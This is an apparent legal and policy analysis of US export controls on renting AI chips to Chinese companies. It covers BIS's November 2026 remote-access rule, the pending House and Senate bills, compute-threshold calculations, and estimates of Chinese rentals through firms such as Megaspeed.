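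BIS has a much better case for restricting the chip's delivery. ECRA directs the Secretary to list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security and foreign policy, and to restrict exports of controlled items to those persons and for those uses. BIS can also attach license conditions that bind both foreign persons and Americans. If the Malaysian firm's supplier knows that the H100s are going into a cluster for a Shanghai company, BIS can require a license because of that planned use, much as it does when a buyer plans to use chips in a Chinese supercomputer.

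The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China set a precedent by making checks on remote users a condition of a license (Federal Register, 2026). Section 744.24 goes further by imposing a license requirement, but ECRA authorizes both license requirements and license conditions.

A challenger could argue that section 744.24 isn't really an end-use control. "End use" normally refers to what someone does with an item, such as designing a missile. Apart from the exception for recommender systems, whether section 744.24 applies depends on how much computing the customer gets and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company from Seoul could train the same model on the same machines without being covered.

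BIS could reply that ECRA also lets it restrict exports based on the foreign person involved, and that it has used the headquarters test since 2023. The challenger might answer that ECRA calls for a "list" of foreign persons, and that every company headquartered in any of more than 20 countries is a category rather than a list. This reading is reasonable, but it would threaten the 2023 test as well as the new rule, and a court would probably hesitate to undo both on that ground.

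The statute's purposes provide another possible limit. According to the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, the government should restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, or when doing so is necessary to significantly further US foreign policy. A Chinese company training a video-editing model could argue that its work meets neither condition. BIS answers that the same amount of computing can train models useful for weapons or cyberattacks, and that it cannot wait to see which kind a customer produces. The original chip controls rest on the same reasoning, so the company's objection would apply equally to them.

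### When the customer changes but the chip does not move

Most of the legal difficulty arises after delivery. When the Malaysian firm loses its bank contract and rents the same H100s to the Shanghai company, no one ships anything, so BIS has to treat the change of customer as an in-country transfer.

The wording of the regulation helps the case for BIS control of rented computing. BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines the term as "a change in end use or end user" within a single foreign country, and Congress used nearly the same words in ECRA two years later. Neither definition requires the item to move or change owners. If a machine that detected fraud for a Malaysian bank is switched to training a model for a Chinese company, its use has changed in ordinary English.

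There are two good objections to treating the Shanghai company as a new end user. The EAR describe an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and the company never receives the chips. The change in end user must also happen within one foreign country, but the company is in China and the chips are in Malaysia. BIS can avoid both objections by relying on a change in end use instead, because the computing takes place in Kuala Lumpur regardless of who wrote the code. The Malaysian firm could still argue that the use has not changed, since it bought the chips to rent out and is still doing so.

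BIS's reading is also hard to reconcile with its 2009 letter, which placed a provider's computing service outside the EAR. If a new customer could be a new end user or bring a new end use, a busy cloud company might make thousands of in-country transfers a day, though the great majority would not require a license. BIS would still have to explain why the service now involves a regulated transaction.

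BIS's legal case is weakest when an existing rental continues unchanged. If the Shanghai company has used the same H100s for the same work since 2024, neither the use nor the user changed when the November rule took effect. It is hard to see what export, reexport or in-country transfer the Malaysian firm would be asking BIS to license. The rule still gives such operators 90 days to obtain a license.

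This may explain why BIS threatens noncompliant operators with "future export restrictions" instead of calling the continued service a violation. BIS has discretion over later shipments even if it has no clear power over a service that is already running. Its legal argument is stronger if the operator buys replacement chips for the Chinese customer, because each delivery is a new transaction.

### US persons and the May 2025 guidance

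BIS had already tried a narrower approach. In a policy statement of May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) updated its earlier cloud letters by describing when existing end-use controls might require a license for AI training. It gave three situations:

- Someone supplies advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for parties headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
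- Someone makes an in-country transfer of chips that a cloud provider already has, knowing that the new user will train models for such parties.
- A US person provides support or performs a contract, service or job, knowing that it may assist such training.

The sentence introducing this list also requires knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by or for military intelligence. Without that requirement, the list would seem to cover almost any Chinese company training a model abroad. The Malaysian firm could know that its Shanghai customer was training a very large language model and still not need a license, as long as it did not know of any such use.

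Crowell & Moring traces the guidance to the EAR's existing prohibitions on certain activities of US persons and on exports for military-intelligence users and uses. BIS had created these "catch-all" controls to stop help for dangerous customers even when an item would not otherwise need a license. In the guidance, BIS explained how they could apply to a training run, but it added no new control on AI training in general or on running a trained model.

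ECRA limits how much further BIS could extend its power over US persons. Apart from activities related to weapons and certain nuclear projects, the statute covers only those related to specific foreign military, security or intelligence services. It clearly covers an American engineer who knowingly maintains a cluster for a Chinese intelligence agency. It probably doesn't cover one who maintains a cluster for a Shanghai shopping company, even if BIS worries that the Chinese government might someday use the company's model. If a remote possibility of military use were enough, the word "specific" would have almost no effect.

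ECRA gives BIS stronger powers over weapons and the listed nuclear projects. BIS can tell an individual US person that a particular service needs a license, and it must deny the license if the activity would make a "material contribution" to the weapon or project. This denial requirement does not cover ordinary commercial AI, or even every service for a foreign intelligence agency.

The power also applies only when a US person is involved. In the EAR, US persons include citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organized in the United States, and people located there. The Malaysian firm is none of these, and it could replace its American engineer with a Korean one. The power is therefore most useful against American cloud companies and foreign projects that need American specialists. The chip-based controls in the November rule apply even if everyone working at the data center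 is Malaysian.

BIS's May 2025 guidance may have discouraged more rentals than it legally restricted. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, written for clients in June 2025, says the guidance documents "are not regulations" but raised expectations for customer checks. BIS also warned that it could put foreign parties on the Entity List for training that might support weapons or military-intelligence uses, even if they had broken no rule. A cautious provider might have turned away a Chinese customer to avoid that risk, but a provider willing to accept it could usually keep renting to the customer.

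The November rule is a general control on large rentals because it removed the need to prove a military purpose. The 2025 guidance, by contrast, was mainly a warning about particular uses.

### The legality of earlier rentals

In the November rule, BIS also took positions on rentals that began before the rule. Morrison Foerster describes these positions as "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that gave remote access to companies from China and other D:5 countries. The firm advises companies to consider their enforcement risk. An operator needs to know whether BIS is asking it to get a license for a lawful business or regards its existing contracts as violations.

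Other lawyers had understood those rentals to be generally lawful. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that, before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving users remote access from places where the chips themselves would need a license. Freshfields had given similar advice in July 2026.

The strongest argument that some earlier deployments were unlawful would rely on the 2023 headquarters test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes that test in the preamble to the November rule as applying to chips exported "for entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau. Chips could be exported "for" a company other than the one that takes delivery. If a seller sent H100s to Malaysia solely to fill a Shanghai company's rental contract, BIS might say that the seller had exported them for the Shanghai company.

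BIS's other statements weaken this argument. It calls the November restrictions new and describes them as an extension of the existing control, which suggests that the existing control did not cover rentals. Its May 2025 statement also tied the license requirement to weapons or military intelligence. That condition would have served little purpose if every chip supplied for a large Chinese rental had needed a license since 2023. BIS's May 2026 assurance to existing data center operators also suggests that rentals were not covered.

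A company accused of violating the old rules could cite this history to argue that it had no fair warning. That defense would be strongest for an ordinary cloud provider that bought chips for many customers and later rented some to a Chinese company. It would be much weaker for a firm that a Chinese company had secretly set up to buy chips on its behalf. In that case, BIS could argue that the Chinese company was the real buyer, without having to call remote access an export.

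### How a court could review the rule

Companies usually challenge federal regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires most agencies to invite public comment before issuing a rule. The APA also lets courts strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, for instance by ignoring important evidence. ECRA exempts BIS's export-control functions under the act from both the APA's rulemaking requirements and its judicial-review provisions, with limited exceptions (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024).

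BIS therefore did not have to take comments before the November rule took effect, but ECRA required advance notice to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, with an explanation of the change. An older export-control statute, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, contained a similar exemption but added that Congress wanted meaningful public comment where practicable. ECRA's section on administrative procedure does not repeat that statement.

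The exemption also protects BIS from the most common objections to a complicated rule. A data center operator could not use the APA to argue that the 12,000,000 TPP threshold was arbitrary, or that BIS had failed to consider the cost to Malaysia. The operator would have to argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers (acted *ultra vires*).

The federal appeals court in Washington heard a claim of this kind in *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo*. BIS had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang, and the company argued that ECRA did not allow export restrictions for human rights violations. Judge Katsas (2022) wrote that the company's claim depended on "clear and mandatory" legal limits. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the court upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction. The summary cites ECRA's separate reference to human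 rights as a foreign-policy goal.

That standard favors BIS in a dispute over rented chips. The Malaysian firm might convince a judge that "in-country transfer" is an awkward description of a new cloud contract. But to win an ultra vires case, it would have to show that BIS had exceeded a clear limit on its authority, and the definition does not require a chip to move. The firm's claim would be stronger if BIS required a license for a rental that had continued unchanged since 2024.

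In another 2022 case, brought by the delivery company FedEx, the same court let BIS hold FedEx liable for aiding export violations without proving that the company knew about them. Judge Millett (2022) wrote that ECRA "legislatively confirmed" the Commerce Department's long-standing authority over sensitive exports. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that the court relied partly on deference to the executive branch in national security and foreign affairs.

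In 2024 the Supreme Court made it harder for agencies to defend doubtful readings of statutes when it overruled the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Moloney (2025) called the rollback of agency power a particular concern for agencies that rely on broad statutory terms, citing BIS's use of "national security" in Entity List decisions as an example.

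*Loper Bright* may matter less for the November rule than for most regulations, because the decision rests on the APA's judicial-review provisions, from which ECRA exempts BIS. Even after the decision, an ultra vires case is not an ordinary dispute over the best reading of a statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court called an ultra vires claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

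BIS would face a greater risk of losing in court if it tried to punish someone for violating the rule than if a company sued before BIS had punished anyone. A defendant in a criminal case could argue that renting out a stationary chip is not an in-country transfer, and the judge would have to decide what the statute means before allowing a conviction. A company fined by BIS could make the same argument, although its case would reach court by a different route.

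Few data center operators would want to test this by breaking the rule. They could face a large fine and lose access to new chips even if they eventually won. Operators that need licenses also have a reason to avoid a public fight with BIS. In November, Morrison Foerster suggested raising concerns with the agency, directly or through trade associations, and in public comments.

### What a statute would add

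Even if the November rule survives in court, the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a different power, to regulate the Shanghai company's use of the chips directly. BIS would no longer have to argue that the Malaysian firm had transferred anything, whether through a new delivery or a change of use. It could require a license for the rental that has continued since 2024 and penalize the customer as well as the data center, though a fine might be impossible to collect in Shanghai.

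The difference is even clearer for chips inside the United States. Renting H100s in Virginia to a foreign customer cannot be an in-country transfer, because ECRA defines that as a change within a *foreign* country. It is also not an export if the chips stay where they are and no controlled technology or software leaves the country. H.R. 2683 would cover this rental because it requires only that the foreign user be in a different place from the chip.

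A statute would also make the authority more secure. A later administration can rescind the November rule, and a court could reject BIS's reading of "in-country transfer". Under H.R. 2683, an administration could still withdraw its regulations, but the next one would not have to derive its authority from definitions written for shipments and transfers. S. 3519 would provide the same security for only 10 years.

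Companies would not necessarily gain stronger protection in court, because both bills would add remote access to the part of ECRA that is already exempt from most APA review. A company could challenge BIS for exceeding the new definition but would have difficulty contesting the Secretary's judgment that use of a chip "could pose a serious risk". The Senate bill's requirement that the use "has demonstrated" a serious risk gives a challenger stronger grounds, though a court might still defer to the government's assessment of the danger.

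Congress could also weaken the November rule by accident. S. 3519 covers customers connected with four countries, while section 744.24 covers every D:5 country and Macau. If S. 3519 became law, a data center operator serving a company from another D:5 country could argue that Congress had settled the limits of BIS's power over remote access. BIS would answer that its power to license chips was separate and unchanged. A sentence in the final bill preserving BIS's existing authority would prevent that dispute.

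## What the bill and the rule would and would not cover

The November 2026 rule and H.R. 2683 would both cover the rental that most worries their supporters, in which a Shanghai company trains a model on a thousand H100s in Kuala Lumpur. Their coverage of other rentals differs because they have different triggers for a license requirement. Under the rule, the trigger is the delivery of a chip or a change in its use abroad, and the requirement then depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Under the bill, any foreign person logging in could trigger the requirement.

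The table applies the bill and the rule to nine cases. For the bill, it shows the most that BIS could require if H.R. 2683 became law and the Secretary of Commerce made the finding of serious risk. BIS could require far less.

| Case | What the November 2026 rule requires | The most BIS could require under H.R. 2683 |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | License for new chips, for switching existing chips to this customer, and for continuing an old rental | License for the remote use itself |
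| Same company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Nothing, if the chips never leave the United States | License |
| Its Singapore subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s | Same as for the parent | License |
| Shanghai company rents 100 H100s in Malaysia | Nothing for the rental, though most new chips for Malaysia need a license anyway | License, since the bill has no threshold |
| Chinese video company rents 5,000 H100s for its recommender system | Nothing for the rental | License |
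| Singapore company with several Chinese investors rents 1,000 H100s | Usually nothing for the rental, unless the computing is for a restricted company | License, as for any foreign person |
| Shanghai company uses a finished model through an API | Probably nothing, but unclear for very heavy use | License |
| Shanghai company downloads open model weights | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Shanghai company rents Chinese-made chips in Malaysia | License only if the chips are subject to the EAR | License only if the chips are subject to the EAR |

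### How much computing 12,000,000 TPP is

BIS tells license applicants to calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of each chip, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the EAR from August 2026. The threshold in section 744.24 presumably works the same way. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A customer needs fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia lists the B200, the chip in Tencent's Japanese deal, at a peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That gives each chip a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them reach the threshold. The fastest version of the later B300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Under the EAR, a chip's TPP is the highest it reaches at any bit length, so this B300 has a TPP of about 60,000 and 200 of them reach the threshold. Those 200 chips fit in three of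 Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

The B300 figure shows a weakness in using TPP this way. Clusters of 200 B300s and 760 H100s are both at the limit, but a customer that trains at 16 bits could do about a third less work on the B300s, because the B300 is not much faster than the B200 at 16 bits.

To see how much training the limit allows, divide the threshold by the bit length. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, and 40 percent of the peak is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

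7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. That is 16 times what a customer just under the limit could perform in about three months, so matching it would take about four years. The abandoned control on model weights applied to private models trained on more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). A customer at the limit would need more than ten years to complete a training run that size.

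However, a Chinese company could repeat one of the best-known Chinese training runs without reaching the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the full training of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s but slower links to other chips. On 760 H800s, the work would take about 3,700 hours, or five months.

DeepSeek-V3 is two years old and far behind the best models of late 2026, so the threshold does prevent customers from training the largest models on a single small rental. But it limits hardware and apparently not rental time, and developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. Unless BIS lowers the TPP threshold, it will permit stronger models each year.

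BIS has used a higher figure for other customers. The AI Diffusion Rule included an exception for shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to any one recipient, about 1,700 H100s. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes the exception as covering amounts of computing that "do not present significant national security risks". Companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau could not use it. Under the November rule, those companies can rent a little under half the exception's limit without triggering section 744.24.

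### Large and small customers in Malaysia

The rule covers the Shanghai company's engineers if they fly to Kuala Lumpur and use the thousand H100s from terminals inside the data center, but the bill would not. H.R. 2683 defines remote access as use from a location other than where the item is, so the engineers would be using the chips remotely only if they logged in from somewhere else, such as a hotel across the road. The rule covers both cases because the data center is providing computing for a Shanghai company.

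A customer that rents 100 H100s uses about 1.6 million TPP, 13 percent of the limit and clearly too little to trigger section 744.24. Ten such customers in one building would together use 15.8 million, which is over the limit, but whether they trigger the section depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts. The BIS preamble refers to a significant volume of computing "to or for an entity" with the relevant headquarters, which suggests a limit for each customer. The BIS summary uses the plural "companies". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to the total for each data center or group of linked data centers, which would add the ten customers together.

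Counting Chinese customers' use together is the safer reading for an operator, and it makes sense if BIS wants to prevent one user from evading the rule by renting under several company names. But it would also mean that whether a small Chinese customer could rent chips might depend on how many other Chinese companies were already using the same building.

The opposite problem arises when one customer uses many providers. Suppose the Shanghai company rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated Malaysian firms. It has 2,800 H100s in total, but no firm exceeds the limit. BIS counts linked data centers together, and according to Morrison Foerster the links can be digital. If the Shanghai company connected the four clusters with its own software, BIS might consider them linked. But section 744.24 requires knowledge, and the four firms might not know about one another.

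Splitting the work between cities slows the training of a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. The slowdown is small if the company is training four separate models or answering users' questions, since each cluster can work alone.

The separate license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries has no threshold and also covers in-country transfers. BIS treats a switch to a large Chinese customer as an in-country transfer. If every change of customer counted as one, a Malaysian firm might need a license to reassign ten H100s from a bank to a hospital. BIS is unlikely to want thousands of such applications, and it can avoid them by treating only the start of the restricted service as a new end use. That reading fits Morrison Foerster's description of a change from a permitted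 use to providing access above the threshold.

### The same rental in Virginia

Suppose the Shanghai company rents its thousand H100s from an American cloud company in Virginia. Under ECRA's definitions, renting out a chip that stays in the United States is neither an export nor an in-country transfer. Shipping the chip to the United States from a factory in Taiwan does not trigger the rule either, because that is an import, not a reexport.

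The preamble to the November rule is less consistent about this than the legal definitions. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "overseas data centers", and it says its purpose is to control the use of computing power in foreign data centers. But it describes the new end-use control as applying to chips for data centers "wherever located". The choice of phrase makes no difference for a chip that never leaves the United States, because "wherever located" describes the data center where someone will use the chip and doesn't remove the requirement for an export.

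The phrase "wherever located" could matter for chips that pass through another country on their way to Virginia. Manufacturers in Mexico assemble many servers for American data centers. A supplier that sends H100s from Taiwan to a Mexican assembly plant is making a reexport. If the supplier knows that the finished servers will go to Virginia to serve the Shanghai company, the chips are destined for a data center that will provide the restricted service. On a literal reading, "wherever located" includes Virginia, so the supplier needs a license, even though it would not need one to ship the same chips straight from Taiwan to Virginia.

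BIS probably did not intend the new control to cover data centers in the United States. Its press release describes the target as "data centers in third countries". The phrase "wherever located" would still have a purpose if it excluded American sites, since it makes clear that a data center in Germany or Japan counts as much as one in Malaysia. But BIS could have excluded American destinations explicitly, as it did in the older headquarters test. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the older test applies to "all destinations outside the United States". Adding "outside the United States" to the new control would settle the question.

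Chips in the United States could also affect whether a cloud company needs a license for deliveries abroad. Suppose the company rents the Shanghai company 400 H100s in Virginia and 400 in Malaysia, and its network treats the two sites as one. Together the 800 chips exceed the threshold. If BIS counts the Virginia chips, the cloud company needs a license for its next delivery to Malaysia, although it could move the whole rental to Virginia without one. An American cloud company with sites abroad therefore has to know how BIS will count its domestic computing.

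BIS's older position is clearest on renting chips located in the United States. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS found no export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server without downloading it. The rule does not change that part of the position.

H.R. 2683 could cover the rental, because the Shanghai company is a foreign person using the chip over a network from a different location. The chip must also be an item "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". According to Latham & Watkins, BIS generally treats that phrase as meaning "subject to the EAR", which covers all items in the United States apart from specific exclusions. The H100 in Virginia meets this test more easily than the one in Malaysia, where jurisdiction depends on the chip's American origin or technology. Once the Secretary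 made the required finding, BIS could require a license.

The sponsors have mostly talked about data centers abroad, but their statements do not exclude American ones. Moolenaar, quoted by Latham & Watkins, complained about Chinese access to American chips in data centers "located outside of China", which includes those in the United States. The narrower Senate bill, S. 3519, would also cover the rental of chips in an American data center if the users were abroad. It would not cover Shanghai engineers who moved to Boston and logged in from there, whereas H.R. 2683 could.

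Until Congress acts, a Shanghai company that cannot rent AI chips in Kuala Lumpur for lack of a license can try to rent them in Virginia. The American provider might refuse, and BIS could still intervene if the provider knew it was helping a weapons program or a Chinese intelligence agency. For an ordinary commercial training run, the rule restricts a Malaysian company's sale of computing but not the same sale by an American company in the United States. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds alone, although the US government can investigate a provider in Virginia far more easily than one in Malaysia.

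### Subsidiaries and Chinese investors

Little changes if the Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary signs the contract. Section 744.24 applies because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China, and under H.R. 2683 the subsidiary would be a foreign person no matter who owned it.

An American subsidiary would face fewer restrictions. A Delaware subsidiary of the Shanghai company can buy or rent H100s in Virginia, because the chips are not exported. Under H.R. 2683, BIS could require a license before engineers in Shanghai logged in to them. But the EAR treat a company organized in the United States as a US person, and the bill covers only access by foreign persons. If the subsidiary's American employees trained the model and sent it to Shanghai, BIS would have difficulty treating any of this as remote access by a foreign person.

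BIS could argue that the employees were acting for the Shanghai parent. The rule's wording would support a similar argument abroad, since section 744.24 covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted company. H.R. 2683 has no equivalent phrase. S. 3519 would not solve the problem, because it requires the user to be outside the United States.

Chinese investment raises a different problem. Consider a company founded and run in Singapore with three Chinese investors:

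- If one Chinese company owns 80 percent, it is probably the ultimate parent, and section 744.24 applies.
- If three unrelated Chinese funds own 30 percent each, Chinese investors own nearly all of the company but none is clearly its parent. The license requirement probably does not apply.
- If the company trains a model for one of its investors in Shanghai, the investor's share no longer matters. The data center is providing computing for a Chinese company.

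The rule also requires data centers and chip sellers to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This inquiry is wider than the license requirement. A Malaysian firm has to find out about the three funds, but it may then conclude that its customer needs no license. The wider inquiry can reveal an investor who has a modest share on paper but controls the company through a contract or is the real user of the chips.

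A headquarters test is easier to apply than a count of every investor's shares, and it would not cover a Singapore startup just because it took some Chinese money. It also gives Chinese founders a reason to move their parent company to Singapore. BIS could dispute the location of the headquarters if the executives stay in Shenzhen, but if they move too, the company may fall outside the control even though its engineers and customers remain largely Chinese.

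H.R. 2683 would let BIS ignore these distinctions and require a license from any foreign company. BIS would more likely copy the headquarters test, because licensing every foreign customer would cover banks and universities that nobody wants to restrict. BIS could also add a majority-ownership test, as it did in 2025 for companies owned by firms on its restricted lists.

### Recommender systems

Section 744.24 will not apply if a Chinese video company rents 5,000 H100s to recommend videos to its users. That is more than six times the threshold, but the rule exempts commercial recommender systems of any size. The exception applies only to the new control on data centers, so the company would still need a license to buy the same chips abroad. A Malaysian provider would also still need a license for new chips under the separate five-country requirement.

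The boundary of the exception is hard to locate. Many companies now use large language models to analyze product descriptions or identify what a video is about. If a company trains such a model for its recommender system, the computing arguably belongs to that system. But the company could then put the same model into a chatbot after the training is complete.

Whether a company needs a license also depends on how BIS counts mixed use. Suppose the video company uses 700 H100s for recommendations and 200 for a chatbot. It is far below the limit if BIS counts only the chatbot's chips, but above it if BIS counts all 900 because some of the work is not exempt. Counting only the chatbot's chips fits the purpose of the exception better, since otherwise a small side project could make a whole shopping site subject to licensing.

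The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it made the exception because these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". That is plausible for weapons design but less convincing for "weaponized disinformation", which BIS also lists among the dangers of advanced AI, because a recommender system decides which posts people see. H.R. 2683 has no such exception, so BIS would have to decide again whether to include one.

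### Using a finished model through an API

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's programs send questions to a model and receive answers. When a Shanghai company uses an API to reach an American model running in Malaysia, its work may move between machines every second.

Old letters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) support treating this as use of hosted software, which is not an export. The new rule makes that less clear because BIS describes the control as covering "direct or indirect access" to computing power and says it wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. A data center that devoted thousands of chips to answering one Chinese company's questions would, in some sense, be providing that company with a large amount of computing.

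Ordinary use is far below the threshold. A model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and each token takes roughly two operations for every parameter the model uses, or 2 × 10^11 operations for a model using 100 billion parameters. A cluster at the threshold, working at 20 percent of its 16-bit peak, could produce about 750,000 tokens a second, or 65 billion a day. A company would need an app with a very large number of users to consume that many.

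The calculation is different if BIS adds all Chinese customers together. A popular American model might answer enough questions from thousands of Chinese companies to occupy 760 H100s, even if no single company used more than a few. The provider would then have to work out what share of its chips was serving Chinese companies at any moment. The rule's measure suits a customer with a fixed block of machines much better than it suits a shared service like this.

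The hardware threshold is also a poor measure of the risk. A Chinese developer that trains its own model on a stronger model's answers can learn a great deal from a small fraction of 65 billion tokens a day. Someone looking for help with a cyberattack might need only a few thousand words. To cover either case, BIS would have to lower the threshold so far that almost every business customer needed a license.

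Under H.R. 2683, BIS could require a license for API access regardless of the amount of computing, because the customer would be using controlled chips or software over a network. S. 3519 covers only infrastructure as a service and would leave out most API access, apparently on purpose. The Senate bill therefore would not give BIS the power to control access to particular models, and the House bill would give it that power without a suitable threshold.

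### Downloading open model weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A Shanghai company that downloads them has a complete copy of the model and can run it on its own machines. This gives the company more than API access would, but it is further from what the rule and the bill are meant to control.

The Export Administration Regulations generally exclude published software and information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* did control model weights, but only those of certain "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private, and the bureau has since removed that control.

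H.R. 2683 would probably not change the result for published model weights. If the weights are not subject to the EAR, they are not an item under the bill's definition, and a company that runs the model on its own computer in Shanghai is not using it remotely. BIS wrote the exclusion for published software into its own regulations and could try to narrow it, but doing so would restrict publication, invite a First Amendment challenge, and have little to do with renting chips.

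The ordinary tests apply once the Shanghai company runs the downloaded model on rented H100s in Malaysia. Using a published model spares the company most of the computing needed for training, but serving the model to millions of people may still take more than 760 H100s. In that case, the threshold limits how widely the company can offer the model from that data center, even though it already has the weights.

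Removing the classification also left the weights of private models without a dedicated control, including those that the Shanghai company trains in Malaysia and takes home and those that an American company sends to a foreign partner. BIS can still use its controls on weapons and military intelligence, as it did in its letter to Anthropic about two named models.

### Renting Chinese-made chips

If BIS denies a license for the H100s, the Malaysian firm could install Huawei's Ascend chips and rent those to the Shanghai company. Under the direct-product test, a Chinese-designed chip can still be subject to the EAR if it is made in a Chinese factory that relies on American machines.

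BIS took this position on Huawei in May 2025, when it warned that several Ascend chips had probably been made in violation of US controls and that companies using them risked penalties. By outside estimates, the Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 12,800. If the chips are subject to the EAR, roughly 940 of them would reach the threshold in section 744.24.

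Huawei is unlikely to ask BIS for a license to ship its own product. BIS would have to pressure the Malaysian firm, for example by threatening its supply of Nvidia chips. A firm that had switched entirely to Huawei would care less about that threat.

The bill, H.R. 2683, would cover remote access only to items already under US jurisdiction, so a Chinese chip made without American technology would remain outside both the bill and the rule. If a Chinese chip is under US jurisdiction, the bill's wording would cover even a company in Shanghai using an Ascend cluster elsewhere in China. BIS could require a license for such use but would have almost no way to enforce the requirement.

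### Who could close the gaps

BIS chose to leave out small rentals and recommender systems, and its headquarters test leaves out many companies with Chinese investors. It could change these choices under its existing powers. A lower threshold would cover more training but would require providers to examine more customers. BIS could instead limit how much computing a customer uses over a year, which would address the five-month DeepSeek example more directly than a lower limit on the number of chips used at once.

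The gap in the Virginia case exists because the law controls exports and transfers instead of use. BIS cannot fix that by rewriting section 744.24, so Congress would have to add remote access to ECRA. Other gaps would remain even then. The House bill relies on jurisdiction that does not cover published weights or chips made without American technology, and an American subsidiary is not a foreign person.

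BIS could settle several disputes simply by clarifying the rule. It could state whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined, whether chips in Virginia count toward a linked total, and how to measure API use. Companies can ask for these clarifications during the public comment period. Until BIS answers, a cautious provider will count everything and may turn away customers BIS did not intend to restrict.

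If H.R. 2683 became law, BIS would have new choices to make about which remote access to control. It could copy the November rule's threshold and exception and apply them to chips in Virginia as well as Malaysia. It could also go beyond AI chips. The 2024 version of the bill included remote access to quantum computers, according to Latham & Watkins, and a measure based on TPP would not work for them.

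## How much restricted computing Chinese companies rent

The case for restricting rentals depends partly on how much Chinese companies rent. Leaked contracts and press investigations describe deals for tens of thousands of advanced chips at a time. The best estimates, from the first half of 2026, put the total at around a million H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of the AI computing available to Chinese companies. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or more, because cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers.

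Analysts usually convert chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba

The most detailed evidence concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose purchases set off the dispute between the Treasury and Commerce departments. Reuters reviewed 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion. That total greatly overstates the hardware Megaspeed bought, because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest approvals.

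Import records give a firmer figure. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used them to trace nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang 2026) cites a later Bloomberg count of at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. At the prices in Megaspeed's contracts, that amount would buy roughly 150,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. The higher figure assumes that Megaspeed bought only the newest chips, which cost less for the same computing power.

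Megaspeed placed its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The orders covered 3,450 servers with H100s, 3,066 with H200s, and 249 systems with GB300s, which belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Judging by the prices, each server probably has eight chips and each GB300 system has 72. If so, Megaspeed ordered about 27,600 H100s, 24,500 H200s and 17,900 GB300s from Aivres.

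Its main Chinese customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 more, under an agreement that runs to March 2028.

Two other Apex agreements match machines that Megaspeed ordered from Aivres. One covers 2,248 computing modules, and Megaspeed ordered exactly 2,248 H200 servers in a single purchase. The other, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Nvidia's specifications put a 72-chip GB300 system at about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, so the 249 systems would supply:

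249 × 180 = 44,820 petaflops

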